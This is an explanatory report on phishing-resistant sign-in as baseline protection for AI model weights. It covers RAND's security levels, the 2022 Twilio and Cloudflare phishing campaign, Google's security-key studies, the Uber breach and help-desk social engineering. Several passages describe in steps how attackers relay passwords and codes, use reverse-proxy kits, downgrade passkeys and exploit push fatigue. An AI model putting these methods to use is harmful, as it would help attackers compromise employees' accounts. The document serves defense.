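# Phishing-resistant sign-in and identity systems as baseline protection for AI model weights

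## Model weights, accounts and sign-in systems

Phishing-resistant sign-in verifies a user's identity with a proof that a fake website cannot collect and reuse. It is part of an organization's identity systems, the software and rules that determine which people and programs may enter its computers and what they may do there. AI developers depend on these systems to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and an attacker who signs in as an employee with access to the weights can copy them without breaking any encryption.

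### What the weights are and who reads them

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights are then stored in ordinary files. A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND assumed sizes of that order and expected the files to grow substantially. Larger files help the defender a little, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice than a transfer of a few documents. Size alone does not prevent theft, since one terabyte crosses a ten-gigabit-per-second line in under fourteen minutes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme to stretch the time a covert copy takes from minutes and hours to days and years.

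Model weights are worth stealing because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). Besides computing power, a thief needs only the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, and RAND thought a thief might infer it from the weights. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which works with AI companies on protecting weights against states. In *Security*, a 2025 talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart added that a thief can remove the developer's safety training.

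Copies of the weights exist in several places at once. During training, a cluster of specialized chips holds the weights in memory and periodically saves copies, called checkpoints, to storage. Inference servers, which answer users' requests, each load a copy. Researchers make more copies to adapt or study the model. RAND counted five environments that need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public service, and "on-premises" deployment, in which another organization runs the model on its own machines. Thiergart said in May 2025 that some researchers still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

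Fewer people need the files than this list suggests. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from the same task force, lists the activities that require direct access as training, inference, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings). A customer of a chat service sends text to an inference server and gets text back, without access to the weights. The people who do have access are mostly researchers, engineers, and storage and cluster administrators, who can often read any file or give someone else permission to read it. Programs do most of the reading. A training job saves and reloads checkpoints around the clock, and every new inference server has to fetch the model before it can answer requests.

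### One sign-in, step by step

Large organizations usually have employees sign in through an identity provider, a service that checks who users are and confirms their identity to other applications, so that each application doesn't have to check passwords itself. This is called single sign-on (SSO) because one sign-in opens many applications. For example, an engineer would sign in through the identity provider to open the cloud console where her team manages stored models.

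1. She opens the console in her browser. The console finds no current session and redirects the browser to the identity provider. An attacker can act before she even starts, with an email or text message whose link leads to a copy of the identity provider's page.

2. She enters her name and password, and the identity provider checks them. The attacker may already have the password, from guessing, from a breach at some other site where she used it too, or from an infostealer, which is malware that copies saved passwords and session data from a computer.

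3. The identity provider asks for another kind of proof, such as a code or a device. This is multi-factor authentication (MFA). The attacker can answer with a relay attack, in which the fake page passes her password and code to the real site at once and keeps the resulting session. Or the attacker can telephone the company's help desk, pose as the engineer and ask for a reset of her second factor, which is one form of voice phishing.

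4. The identity provider may check further conditions, for instance whether she is using a managed device, a computer enrolled with her employer. It then writes a short statement that gives her identity, the application it is meant for and the time at which it expires, and signs the statement with a private key. In SAML, one of the two common standards, this is an assertion; in OpenID Connect, the other, it is an ID token. An attacker who steals the signing key can write valid statements for any user, with no password or second factor. Control of an administrator's account at the identity provider comes close to that, because administrators can reset other people's factors.

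5. Her browser carries the signed statement to the console. The console verifies the signature, the intended recipient and the expiry time, and then issues a session token, the data that a browser keeps after sign-in and shows instead of signing in again. The identity provider leaves a session token of its own in the browser, which is why the next application opens without another prompt. An application that skips one of these checks may accept a statement meant for a different application, or a forged one.

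6. From then on the browser presents the session token with every request. Until it expires, the console usually asks for nothing more. An attacker who copies the token from her laptop and loads it into another browser looks to the console like the engineer herself, and the quality of her password and second factor no longer matters.

These protections cover only the applications that use SSO. If the console also accepts a local password left over from before the company adopted SSO, an attacker can bypass the identity provider.

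RAND's catalog of 38 ways to steal weights lists attacks on sign-in under three of its nine headings. One, compromise of existing credentials, includes guessed passwords, exposed credentials and deceived employees. Another, undermining the access control system itself, includes flaws in the sign-in software and theft of secret material that a protocol depends on. The third, bypassing the system, includes less secure alternative ways to sign in and incorrect settings. Better sign-in does little against the attacks under the other six headings, which include physical break-ins, bribery and tampering with suppliers.

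### Second factors

Four kinds of second factor recur in recent breaches, and an attacker has to do quite different things to get past each one.

- Text message: the identity provider sends a code to the user's phone number, and anyone who takes over the number or gets the user to type the code into a fake page can use it.
- App code: an app computes a short code from a stored secret and the current time, which removes the dependence on the phone number but still leaves a code that a fake page can relay.
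- Push approval: the user's phone shows a request and the user taps to accept, so the attacker needs one careless tap, and may send request after request until it comes (push fatigue).
- Security key: a small hardware device holds a private key and signs a challenge from the site, and because the signature is valid only for the genuine site's address, a fake site gains nothing from it.

Only the security key in this list is phishing-resistant. Passkeys do the same job with a credential on a phone or computer, and they use the same open standards, FIDO2 and WebAuthn.

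### Who you are and what you may do

The six steps above are authentication, which establishes who is making a request. Authorization is separate and covers what that person or program may do. After the engineer signs in, a different set of rules determines whether she may list the stored models, read one, copy it elsewhere, or change the rules themselves.

If authentication fails, a stranger can sign in under an engineer's name and do everything she is allowed to do. If authorization is also too loose, the intruder can do more damage, because an account that only needed to read some log files may also be able to read the weights. RAND's list of measures for even the weakest level of protection includes the principle of least privilege, which means giving each account only the permissions its work requires. An intruder's first account seldom has the access they want, so they try to gain more,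 and RAND lists this expansion of illegitimate access as a separate attack.

Programs have accounts too. An inference server cannot touch a security key when it fetches a model, so it proves its identity with a machine credential, which may be a key, a token or a certificate. This is often just a string of characters in a configuration file. If the string stays valid for years and someone leaves it in a shared code repository, a stranger can use it from anywhere to download whatever the program was allowed to read. A developer's weights can be stolen this way even if all its staff have security keys.

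### Five security levels

RAND grades protection for weights from SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, which RAND defined by the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND study, reprints the definitions.

| Level | Attackers it should likely stop | Rough size of one operation |
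|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer means but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
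| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, with access built over decades |

RAND defined SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" stop their attackers, but SL5 only as a system for which someone could plausibly claim this. The levels are cumulative. RAND offered the measures under each level as a starting point for security teams and said they were not a compliance standard. The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

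RAND places sign-in controls near the bottom of its scale, with MFA and SSO at SL1 and FIDO authentication with hardware security keys, for sensitive interactions with the weights, at SL2. Its advice for SL2 is mostly about covering every account and system, and it gives correct enforcement of MFA as one example. SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND called one of the biggest risks at that level. An outsider with an employee's session token has much the same access as an insider, and RAND noted that the SL3 measures against disloyal staff also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as staff.

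### Why criminals and opportunists are the test

Sign-in controls help most against attackers who have few other ways in. Experts surveyed by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated exposed credentials and social engineering (deceiving people into giving access) as feasible attacks even for amateurs. According to the study, these attacks succeed mainly because of human and process failures on the defender's side. The ratings concern algorithmic insights, the techniques behind a model, which are scattered across laptops, chats and documents. They therefore probably overstate how far an amateur with one stolen password would get toward weights on a guarded server. Attackers with few resources would probably still try attacks in much the same order.

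Differences in budget explain much of that order. RAND used $500,000 as an illustrative price for buying or developing an attack on the Chrome browser that lets an outsider run code on the victim's machine. An opportunist with $10,000 cannot afford that. A syndicate with $1 million could, but it has cheaper options, such as a telephone call. A state that already has a stock of such attacks pays little extra to use one again, and it can also intercept communications or recruit an employee. A state may get in even when a developer's security keys work properly, but a criminal can get in with a bought password only if the developer lacks a control that is available off the shelf.

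Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, drew a similar boundary for its ASL-3 Security Standard, its tier of protection for models above certain capability thresholds. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy, the attackers in scope included criminal hacker groups, organized cybercrime, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and the company's own employees. State programs were in scope only where they used broad, untargeted techniques.

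Protection against criminals seems a reasonable first goal because states also use simple methods such as phishing. RAND gives the example of Operation Aurora, which compromised trade secrets of Google and other American companies through a targeted phishing campaign. As a final goal, stopping criminals may be too easy a test if states are the thieves most worth worrying about.

### Where the laboratories stand

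There is little public evidence on how well AI developers meet these levels. In her talk of 30 May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that a few very advanced ones might be starting on SL4, and that some were still much lower. She presented this as her own estimate and said that nobody states such things publicly. Her position makes the estimate useful because the task force works with the people concerned. Its draft standard thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for their contributions. However, she gave no evidence for any single laboratory, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

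*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newer commentary from spring 2026, rates frontier companies slightly higher, as "broadly equivalent" to SL3 with a few measures closer to SL4. Its main example is Anthropic, which reported in February 2026 that it allowed only approved programs to run, an SL4 measure. Anthropic also reported limiting outgoing data, though through the network rather than through hardware as SL4 requires. The commentary also lists recent lapses at Anthropic, including a report that access provided to a contractor let unauthorized users reach its restricted Mythos Preview model in April 2026. The reported incident involved use of the model, not theft of its weights, but SL3 should make such access failures rare.

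*After Mythos*, a policy memo by Rosen and Covino from the same spring, is less favorable. It says the security of most frontier companies leaves them open to highly capable criminals as well as states. That is hard to reconcile with SL3, which by definition should likely stop a crime syndicate. Neither text documents its judgment company by company, and they may differ because of how strictly each applies the word "likely."

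Published commitments about future models are weak evidence of present practice. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, pointed out in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. There is less dispute about SL5, the highest level. RAND judged it unattainable in 2024, and the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is meant to make it possible by 2028 or 2029.

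A single grade for a whole company also hides differences in how well its systems are protected. RAND treats different kinds of attack as independent paths to the weights, so strong controls on one do not make up for a gap on another. A laboratory may protect its training cluster at roughly SL4 but still have an old contractor account that needs only a password to read the cluster's storage.

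## Twilio and Cloudflare: codes and security keys under one attack

In the summer of 2022, criminals sent employees of more than a hundred companies text messages that linked to fake sign-in pages. Some employees of Twilio, which sells text-message and telephone services to other businesses, entered their sign-in details, and the attackers gained access to customer data. Three employees of Cloudflare, which sells internet infrastructure and security services, entered their passwords, but the attackers could not sign in because Cloudflare required every employee to use a security key. Both companies published accounts of the attack, so outsiders can compare how two different sign-in systems performed against the same attackers.

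### The two attacks

According to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022), a caller talked an employee into giving up sign-in details on 29 June and obtained contact information for a small number of customers. Twilio ended that access within 12 hours. In mid-July, attackers, probably the same ones, sent hundreds of text messages to current and former employees. The messages appeared to come from the IT department and said that a password had expired or a schedule had changed. They linked to addresses such as `twilio-okta.com` and `twilio-sso.com`, where a page imitated Twilio's sign-in page at Okta, the identity provider that both Twilio and Cloudflare used.

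Some employees entered their details, and the attackers used those details to open internal administrative tools. Twilio discovered this on 4 August and last saw unauthorized activity on 9 August. Its count of affected customers rose from about 125 to 163 and then to 209, out of more than 270,000. The attackers also got into 93 accounts on Authy, Twilio's app for sign-in codes, and registered extra devices to them. Twilio found no evidence that the attackers had obtained its customers' passwords, authentication tokens or API keys (the strings programs use to identify themselves to a service).

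The attack on Cloudflare was over much sooner. Someone registered `cloudflare-okta.com` at 22:13 UTC on 20 July. At about 22:50, at least 76 employees received texts within one minute, as did some of their relatives, and staff began reporting the messages almost at once. By 22:52 the security team had confirmed that the company's web filter blocked the address on company devices. The team warned all staff at 22:58, and the hosting provider took the site down at 23:26. Three employees had entered their passwords by then. Cloudflare (2022) found sign-in attempts in its logs that used the correct password but failed when asked for a security key. It reset the three employees' passwords at 23:37.

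The security company Group-IB linked the two attacks. It found the same image and the same software on 169 fake domains, including ones that imitated Twilio and Cloudflare. It also recovered 9,931 sets of user credentials and 5,441 MFA codes that the fake pages had collected since March 2022 from people at 136 or more organizations. The true number of organizations is unknown because two thirds of the records lacked a company email address. Group-IB's *0ktapus campaign*, a press release, describes the accounts as compromised, but the count includes stolen passwords like Cloudflare's three, which do not prove that anyone signed in with them.

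### How the relay worked

The attackers needed both the password and a fresh code, and they collected them in the following order.

1. The employee opened the link and saw a copy of the company's Okta page, which asked for a username and password.
2. The fake page sent both to a channel on the messaging service Telegram, which the attackers were watching.
3. An attacker typed them into the real sign-in page. The real page accepted the password and asked for a code.
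4. The fake page, meanwhile, showed the employee a second form, which also asked for the code. The employee typed it in, and it went to the same channel.
5. The attacker entered the code on the real page before it expired and received a session.

This procedure does not break the code system. The code proves to the real site that somebody has the phone, but it contains no information about the page where the employee typed it. The site therefore cannot distinguish an employee from an attacker who has just received the code from one.

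Group-IB concluded that the attackers had to do the copying by hand, since the fake pages could not interact with the real ones. It also suspected they were inexperienced, because after taking the code the fake page downloaded AnyDesk, a legitimate remote-control program, even though many victims had opened the link on a phone, where the download was useless. Twilio and Cloudflare both called the attack sophisticated, whereas Group-IB described its methods as low-skill. Group-IB is more convincing about the tools, but the preparation was better. The attackers had matched names to mobile numbers at many companies, and Okta thought they had probably bought this information from commercial data brokers. All of this is within the means of the opportunists and small criminal groups in the lower half of RAND's scale.

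Attackers now automate this procedure with a reverse proxy, a server on the fake site that relays all traffic between the victim and the real site. The victim sees the real site's responses and completes a real sign-in, and the proxy then copies the session token. Expiry times no longer give much protection, because the code reaches the real site within a second or so. Proofpoint, another security company, names Evilginx, EvilProxy and Tycoon as kits for these relay attacks, and criminals can also rent the whole service with a point-and-click interface. Okta described a July 2026 campaign that used this method, sending links by text message and capturing passwords, codes and session tokens. In 2026 Silent Push's *Special Alert* also warned of live phishing against single sign-on accounts at more than 100 large companies.

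The breach at Twilio also let the attackers get codes without a second mistake by the victim. Okta used Twilio to send sign-in codes by text. According to Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine*, the attackers searched Twilio's console for 38 phone numbers, nearly all of which belonged to people connected with one organization. Okta believes they entered previously stolen passwords to trigger the text messages, then read the codes in the console. Each code was valid for five minutes. A company that uses text message codes therefore also depends on the security of the business that sends them.

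### How good the comparison is

This case comes fairly close to a natural experiment, in which chance or circumstance, instead of a researcher, gives similar groups different treatments. The attackers, software, identity provider and month were the same, and employees at both companies fell for the fake page, but Cloudflare had security keys throughout and Twilio did not.

However, Twilio never stated which second factor its staff had used. They probably had codes, or something equally easy to relay, since the attackers' pages collected codes and Twilio gave FIDO2 keys to all employees afterwards. The companies also differed in more than their second factor. Cloudflare had a security team on duty around the clock, a web filter that blocked the domain within minutes, and staff who reported the messages immediately. Twilio faced repeated waves as the attackers moved between phone carriers and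 hosting companies, while Cloudflare had seen only one wave when it published its account. Cloudflare also sells several of the products it credited, so it had a commercial reason to present the attack this way.

The failed sign-ins at Cloudflare are better evidence for security keys than the comparison with Twilio. The attackers entered correct passwords on the real page, and the security key stopped them. The filter and the warning had come too late for three people. If Cloudflare had used codes, at least one of the three would probably have typed one in, because the fake page was ready to request it and Group-IB's data contain more than five codes for every ten sets of credentials. Cloudflare's quick response would probably not have kept the intruders out, but it would have limited how long they stayed, to 47 minutes at most if resetting the passwords and sessions had been enough to remove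 them.

Okta reported that the same attackers had also tried to phish its staff on several occasions and failed because of its "strong authentication policies." It did not name the second factor or say whether anyone had entered a password.

### How a security key signs in

Security keys rely on public-key cryptography, which uses a pair of mathematically related keys. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. *Security Keys*, a paper by Google engineers Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, describes the original design for the web. That design became an open standard called U2F, which FIDO2 and WebAuthn later extended. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, published the current version of WebAuthn, *Web Authentication* (2026), as Level 3 on 25 August 2026. Level 1 dates from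 March 2019.

In the standard, the relying party is the site that needs to identify a user. The relying party ID is the site's domain, such as `example.com`. An origin is more specific because it includes the protocol and the full host name, as in `https://login.example.com`.

An employee first has to register the key with her account:

1. The site sends her browser a random number, called a challenge, together with its relying party ID.
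2. The browser checks that the page really belongs to that domain and passes the request to the security key.
3. She touches the key. It generates a new key pair that it will use only for this site.
4. The security key returns the public key and a credential ID, which identifies the pair. It may add an attestation certificate, which shows what make of device it is. The site stores the public key and credential ID with her account.

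The private key never leaves the device in usable form. In the version that Lang and colleagues built, the credential ID is the private key, encrypted with a secret that only the device holds. The site stores this encrypted copy and returns it at each sign-in. A device with little memory can therefore serve any number of sites, and a thief who steals a site's database gets no usable private key.

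Later sign-ins use the registered pair:

1. The site sends a fresh challenge and the credential ID.
2. The browser writes a short record, called the client data, which contains the challenge and the origin of the page that made the request. WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in software, points out that the browser takes the origin from its own navigation, so code on the page cannot change it.
3. The browser sends the security key a hash of the client data (a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes), the credential ID and the relying party ID.
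4. The security key checks that the credential belongs to that relying party ID. If it does not, the key refuses.
5. The employee touches the key, which raises an internal counter by one and signs.
6. The site checks the signature with the stored public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it sent, that the origin and relying party ID are its own, and that the counter has gone up.

In symbols, the security key computes

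signature = Sign(private key, A ‖ SHA-256(client data))

where ‖ joins two pieces of data and SHA-256 is the hash function. A begins with the SHA-256 hash of the relying party ID, followed by a marker that shows whether somebody touched the key, and the counter. The fresh challenge makes an old signature worthless, and the touch prevents malware from signing silently in the background. If somebody manages to clone the device, the counter may reveal it, because the site will see the number fall from one sign-in to the next. Protection against phishing comes from the domain and origin, which are both inside the signed data.

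### A real address and a lookalike

Suppose an AI developer's real sign-in page is at `login.example.com`, with the relying party ID `example.com`, and an attacker has bought `example-login.com`. The right-hand end of an address shows who owns it, so only the owner of `example.com` can create `login.example.com`, but anyone can register the similar-looking `example-login.com`. The 2022 attackers used the same trick with `cloudflare-okta.com`, which had nothing to do with `okta.com`.

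An engineer opens the fake page and enters her password, which the attacker's proxy passes to the real site. The real site accepts it and replies with a challenge and her credential ID. If she used an app code, she would type it in and the attacker would have a session. With a security key, the attacker needs her key to sign that challenge, and each way of getting the signature fails.

- The fake page can ask for a signature for `example.com`. The browser compares this with the page's own address, sees that the page does not belong to `example.com`, and refuses. The request never reaches the security key.
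- The fake page can ask for a signature for `example-login.com`. The browser allows this, since the page does belong to that domain. But the credential belongs to `example.com`, so the security key rejects it. It returns the same error as for a credential it has never seen, and the fake site cannot even learn that the credential is genuine.
- The fake page can persuade her to register a new credential with `example-login.com` and forward a signature from that. The real site checks it against the public key it has on file, and the check fails.
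- The attacker can alter the origin in the client data on its way to the real site. That changes the hash, and the signature no longer matches.

The attack normally fails at the second or fourth step of the sign-in, before a usable signature exists. This holds even if the engineer is completely fooled, as the three employees at Cloudflare were. That is the main advantage over training people to check the address bar, which works only if they check every time.

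Level 3 of the standard loosened this rule slightly. PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* reported that a company with several web domains can let one passkey work on all of them. Browsers take the list of approved domains from the real site, so an attacker cannot simply add a lookalike, but companies that use the feature have to guard the list.

Some attackers can still produce the right origin. The browser supplies the origin, so malware that fully controls an employee's computer can misuse a sign-in while she is making one. Lang and colleagues also considered an opponent who redirects network traffic and holds a forged certificate for the genuine domain, so that the browser accepts the fake site as real. Their design included an identifier for the encrypted connection "when possible," so that the real site could detect someone in the middle.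 This attack is far more difficult than buying a domain, and is mostly a concern with states. A criminal is more likely to wait until the employee has signed in and then steal the session token, which a security key does not protect.

### What Google measured

Google was an early large user of security keys and published evidence about them from its own staff and from ordinary accounts.

Google's rollout of security keys involved more than 50,000 employees at the time of the paper by Lang and colleagues. During the period they examined, 3% of sign-ins with one-time codes failed, compared with none with security keys. Signing in with a key was also faster, and codes produced more support requests throughout the transition. Google gave each employee about two keys and still judged the change worth the money. The paper has little evidence about attacks because, as Lang and colleagues acknowledged,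 the benefit consists of incidents that did not happen.

A Google spokesperson told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that the company, which had more than 85,000 employees by then, had had "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since it made security keys mandatory in early 2017. Cloudflare's *The (hard) key to stop phishing* (2022) makes a similar claim about the period since the company replaced one-time codes with keys. Both claims depend on the company's ability to detect takeovers, and neither includes a figure for the years before the change. They support the view that phishing rarely or never works against staff with keys, but they cannot show how much of the improvement came from the keys rather than from other changes.

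In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) studied ordinary accounts using Google's records from February to May 2018. When a sign-in looks suspicious, for example because it comes from a new country, Google asks for extra proof, called a challenge. The researchers collected challenges that Google had shown to three kinds of attacker: 300,000 to automated bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to people who had targeted specific accounts. To find the phishers, they took 400,000 accounts whose valid passwords phishers had stolen and searched for later sign-ins that used the same tools as the hijackers. For each type of challenge, they calculated a prevention rate, the percentage of challenges that attackers did not pass.

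Bots passed none of the challenges that required a phone or a security key. Phishers passed 4% of text-message challenges and 1% of push prompts. Targeted attackers passed 24% of text-message challenges and 10% of prompts. The researchers thought prompts stopped more attacks than texts because a prompt shows the device and location of whoever is signing in, so a careful user may notice that something is wrong.

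Security keys prevented 100% of attacks in every group, but this result is based on very few cases. The margin of error was 28 percentage points for phishing and 25 for bots, which is consistent with roughly ten attempts in each group. Only two targeted attacks met a security key, and both failed. *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019), Google's public summary, reported that no user who relied exclusively on keys had fallen victim to targeted phishing. That is accurate, but readers of the summary could not know how few attempts there had been. The case for security keys rests mainly on how they work, which the small sample does not contradict.

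The high prevention rates for codes call for even more caution now. The study counted an attack as prevented whenever the attacker did not pass the challenge, even if he gave up, and phishers skipped 38% of the text-message challenges without trying to answer. The 96% figure therefore reflects how hard phishers tried in 2018, when many could not relay a code, much more than what a code can withstand today. Thomas and Moscicki also described groups who would break into a chosen account for about $750, which is within the budget that RAND assigns to its weakest class of attacker. If such groups made the study's targeted attempts, text-message codes were already failing about a quarter of the time against a very cheap attack.

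### Five second factors compared

The last column of the table gives the share of challenges that attackers failed to pass in the study by Doerfler and colleagues. Number matching, a later addition to push approval, requires the user to type a number shown on the sign-in page into the phone.

| Second factor | What a relay attacker gets | Other ways around it | Phishers / targeted attackers stopped, 2018 |
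|---|---|---|---|
| Text message | A code that works for minutes or longer | Taking over the phone number; reading the sender's systems | 96% / 76% |
| App code | A code that works for about 30 to 60 seconds | Theft of the phone or the stored secret | 94% / too few cases |
| Push approval | An approval, because the user expects a prompt and accepts it | Push fatigue | 99% / 90% |
| Push with number matching | An approval, because the fake page can show the real page's number | A caller who tells the victim which number to type | Not measured |
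| Security key | Nothing usable | A weaker fallback; an attacker's key on the account; a stolen session token | 100% in about ten cases / two of two |

Number matching works against push fatigue because someone who receives an unexpected request has no number to type. It does not link the approval to the address of the page, so a relay attack still works. An organization that cannot issue security keys immediately benefits from number matching, but should not count it as phishing-resistant.

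For most accounts, any factor in the table is much better than none. But staff who can reach model weights are worth a targeted attack, so for them the difference between preventing 76% of attacks and preventing all of them matters. An attacker with a list of 76 employees, as in the Cloudflare campaign, needs to succeed with only one of them.

### Weaker fallback methods

A security key protects an account only if the attacker cannot use a different factor instead. Many identity providers let users register several factors and offer a link such as "sign in another way." A fake page can therefore ask only for a code.

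In August 2025, Proofpoint's *Don't Phish-let Me Down* demonstrated how to steer a victim to a weaker sign-in method. Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider, did not support passkeys in some browsers, such as Safari on Windows, so the researchers used an Evilginx proxy to tell Microsoft that the victim was using an unsupported browser. Microsoft's page showed an error and asked the victim to choose another method. The victim entered a code from an app, and the proxy captured the password and session token. The sign-in never used the passkey, so its cryptography offered no protection. The attack works only if the account has another factor registered, which Proofpoint noted is usually the case because administrators want a way to recover accounts.

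Proofpoint had not seen criminals use its technique and thought attackers had easier targets in accounts with ordinary MFA or none. A month earlier, the security firm Expel had reported a real attack that seemed to defeat FIDO. Goodin (2025), in *Phishers have found a way to downgrade—not bypass—FIDO MFA*, concluded that the attackers had moved the victim to a weaker form of sign-in without breaking the standard. The origin check was intact in both cases, but the accounts were vulnerable because of how their owners had configured them.

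Organizations keep fallbacks because users do not always complete security-key requests. In the Google study, users with two-factor authentication completed 67% of security-key requests, compared with 82% of text-message requests. Nearly everyone who presented a key succeeded, so the difference came from people who skipped the request or gave up, perhaps because they did not have the key with them. A fallback also keeps people from being locked out if they lose the only key on an account.

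The solution is to make the fallback as strong as the main method, for instance with a second security key stored somewhere safe. Google issued about two keys per employee, so many employees already had a spare. The identity provider should then refuse codes for that account and reject unsupported browsers instead of offering an alternative. An organization that cannot do this everywhere can start with its most sensitive applications. Okta recommends separate rules for these, including a new sign-in each time somebody opens them and access only from registered or managed devices. For an AI developer, the cloud console that manages stored models would be an obvious candidate. Cloudflare went further and required a key for every application, including older ones that did not support keys, by placing its own access-control service in front of them.

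### Enrolment

The identity provider accepts any key registered to an account. If an employee can add a new key after signing in with a password and a text-message code, an attacker who relays the password and the code can add a key too. He then has a phishing-resistant credential of his own, which may keep working after the employee changes her password.

In the 2022 campaign, the attackers registered additional devices to 93 Authy accounts, and those devices could generate the same sign-in codes as the owners' phones. Twilio had to find and remove them, and it advised users to turn off the setting that allows additional devices. In many telephone attacks since then, callers have asked a help desk to reset an employee's sign-in factors so that they could enrol their own.

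A safer procedure is to require an existing security key before adding another to an account. Employees then need to prove their identity another way, such as in person or through their manager, only when they get their first key or replace a lost one. An organization can also register keys before handing them out, so that new employees never rely on a password alone. Alerting account owners whenever a sign-in factor changes will not prevent an attack, but it will shorten one.

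### Passkeys that stay and passkeys that travel

Relay attacks fail against every passkey, because passkeys use the same origin check as security keys. Passkeys differ in where they store the private key. A device-bound passkey stays on one piece of hardware, such as a separate security key or a protected chip in a laptop. A synced passkey is copied through a cloud service, such as one run by Apple, Google, or a password manager company, so that it works on all of a person's devices.

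Synced passkeys survive the loss of a phone, because a new phone receives them after the owner signs in to the cloud service. For consumers, they are a great improvement over a password and a text message. For an employer, however, the private key is now only as safe as the cloud account and its recovery process. The large providers encrypt the synced copies, so an attacker normally needs more than the account's password to read them. But the account may be a personal one that the employer doesn't control or monitor, and the passkey may sync to a family computer that lacks the protections of a managed device.

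Device-bound passkeys are the better choice for access to model weights. An attacker has to get hold of the device or control the computer it is plugged into, which rules out most remote attackers. A site can enforce this choice at registration by accepting only devices whose attestation certificate shows an approved model, a check that synced passkeys generally cannot pass. The drawback is again that people lose devices, so each person needs two, and the help desk needs a strict procedure for replacing them.

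## Uber, MGM and ReliaQuest: push approvals and help-desk calls

The attackers who broke into Twilio used a fake page to collect codes, but other criminals rely more on persuasion. They pester or telephone an employee until she approves a sign-in on her own phone, or they call the company's help desk, pose as the employee and ask for new sign-in details. Either way, the attacker gets into an account even though the sign-in system works as designed. Attackers persuaded a contractor at Uber in 2022 and an employee of the security company ReliaQuest in 2026. In 2023, attackers reportedly persuaded the help desk at the casino and hotel company MGM Resorts.

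### Uber: one approval after many requests

In September 2022 an attacker signed in to Uber using an outside contractor's account. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), he had probably bought the contractor's password on the dark web after malware on the contractor's personal device exposed it. The account also required push approval, so each sign-in attempt with the password sent a request to the contractor's phone. This blocked the attacker at first, but he kept trying until the contractor accepted a request.

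The attacker's account differs from Uber's. *Uber is taken for a ride by a hacker again*, an article by the security firm HALOCK, reports his claim that he texted an employee while posing as corporate IT and persuaded the employee to reveal a password. In messages that security researchers shared at the time, he said he had sent approval requests for more than an hour and then, posing as IT, told the contractor that they would stop if he accepted one. Uber mentions no such message. The attacker could have both bought the password and sent a fake message from IT, and the message would explain why the contractor accepted a request after holding out against several.

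From there the attacker moved to other employees' accounts and gained elevated permissions in tools including Google's office software and Slack, Uber's chat system. KPMG's *Lessons to learn from the Uber security breach* (2022) describes a shared folder on the internal network that held scripts containing administrator credentials. According to press accounts, these credentials gave access to the system where Uber kept its other administrator passwords. Uber's update does not mention the scripts. Screenshots from the attacker showed Uber's accounts at Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, as well as the console its security team used to respond to incidents.

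The damage was modest. The attacker posted a message to the whole company on Slack, made some internal sites display an image, and downloaded Slack messages and some invoice data. Uber's investigation, still under way when it published these findings, found no changes to its code and no access to customer data in cloud storage. But these findings cover only what he chose to do. If the screenshots were genuine, an attacker with the same access who wanted to avoid notice might have been able to copy files from the cloud accounts, and AI developers keep model checkpoints in such accounts.

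A London jury found in 2023 that the intruder was Arion Kurtaj, a British teenager in the hacking group Lapsus$. In RAND's terms, he was much closer to SL2's capable individual than to a syndicate. A security key would have stopped him because the contractor would have had no request to accept. Allowing sign-in only from managed devices would probably have stopped him too, since he was using his own computer.

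### What number matching fixes

With number matching, repeated requests alone would have failed against Uber's contractor, who would have had no number to type. But many attackers now also talk to their victims. If Uber's intruder really did send a message posing as IT, he would only have needed to include the number in it. Okta's *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (2026) describes software that criminals rent for this purpose. A typical attack runs as follows.

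1. The caller finds out employees' names, the applications they use and the telephone number of IT support.
2. He puts up a copy of the company's sign-in page and calls an employee. Her phone displays the company's own number, because he has faked the caller ID.
3. He gives a reason, such as a security requirement, for her to open the page. He relays her username and password to the real page, as the 2022 attackers did, and sees which second factor it requests.
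4. From a control panel, he changes what the fake page shows her. If the real page has sent a push request, he tells her to expect one, and the fake page displays a notice that a request is on its way. If the real page shows a number, he reads it to her.

At Uber the requests came without warning, but here the employee expects the request because both the caller and the screen have given her a reason for it. Okta concluded that such kits can defeat any second factor that is not phishing-resistant. Okta sells a competing sign-in method, but this commercial interest does not weaken its argument here, because a person can read out a code or a number but not a security key's signature.

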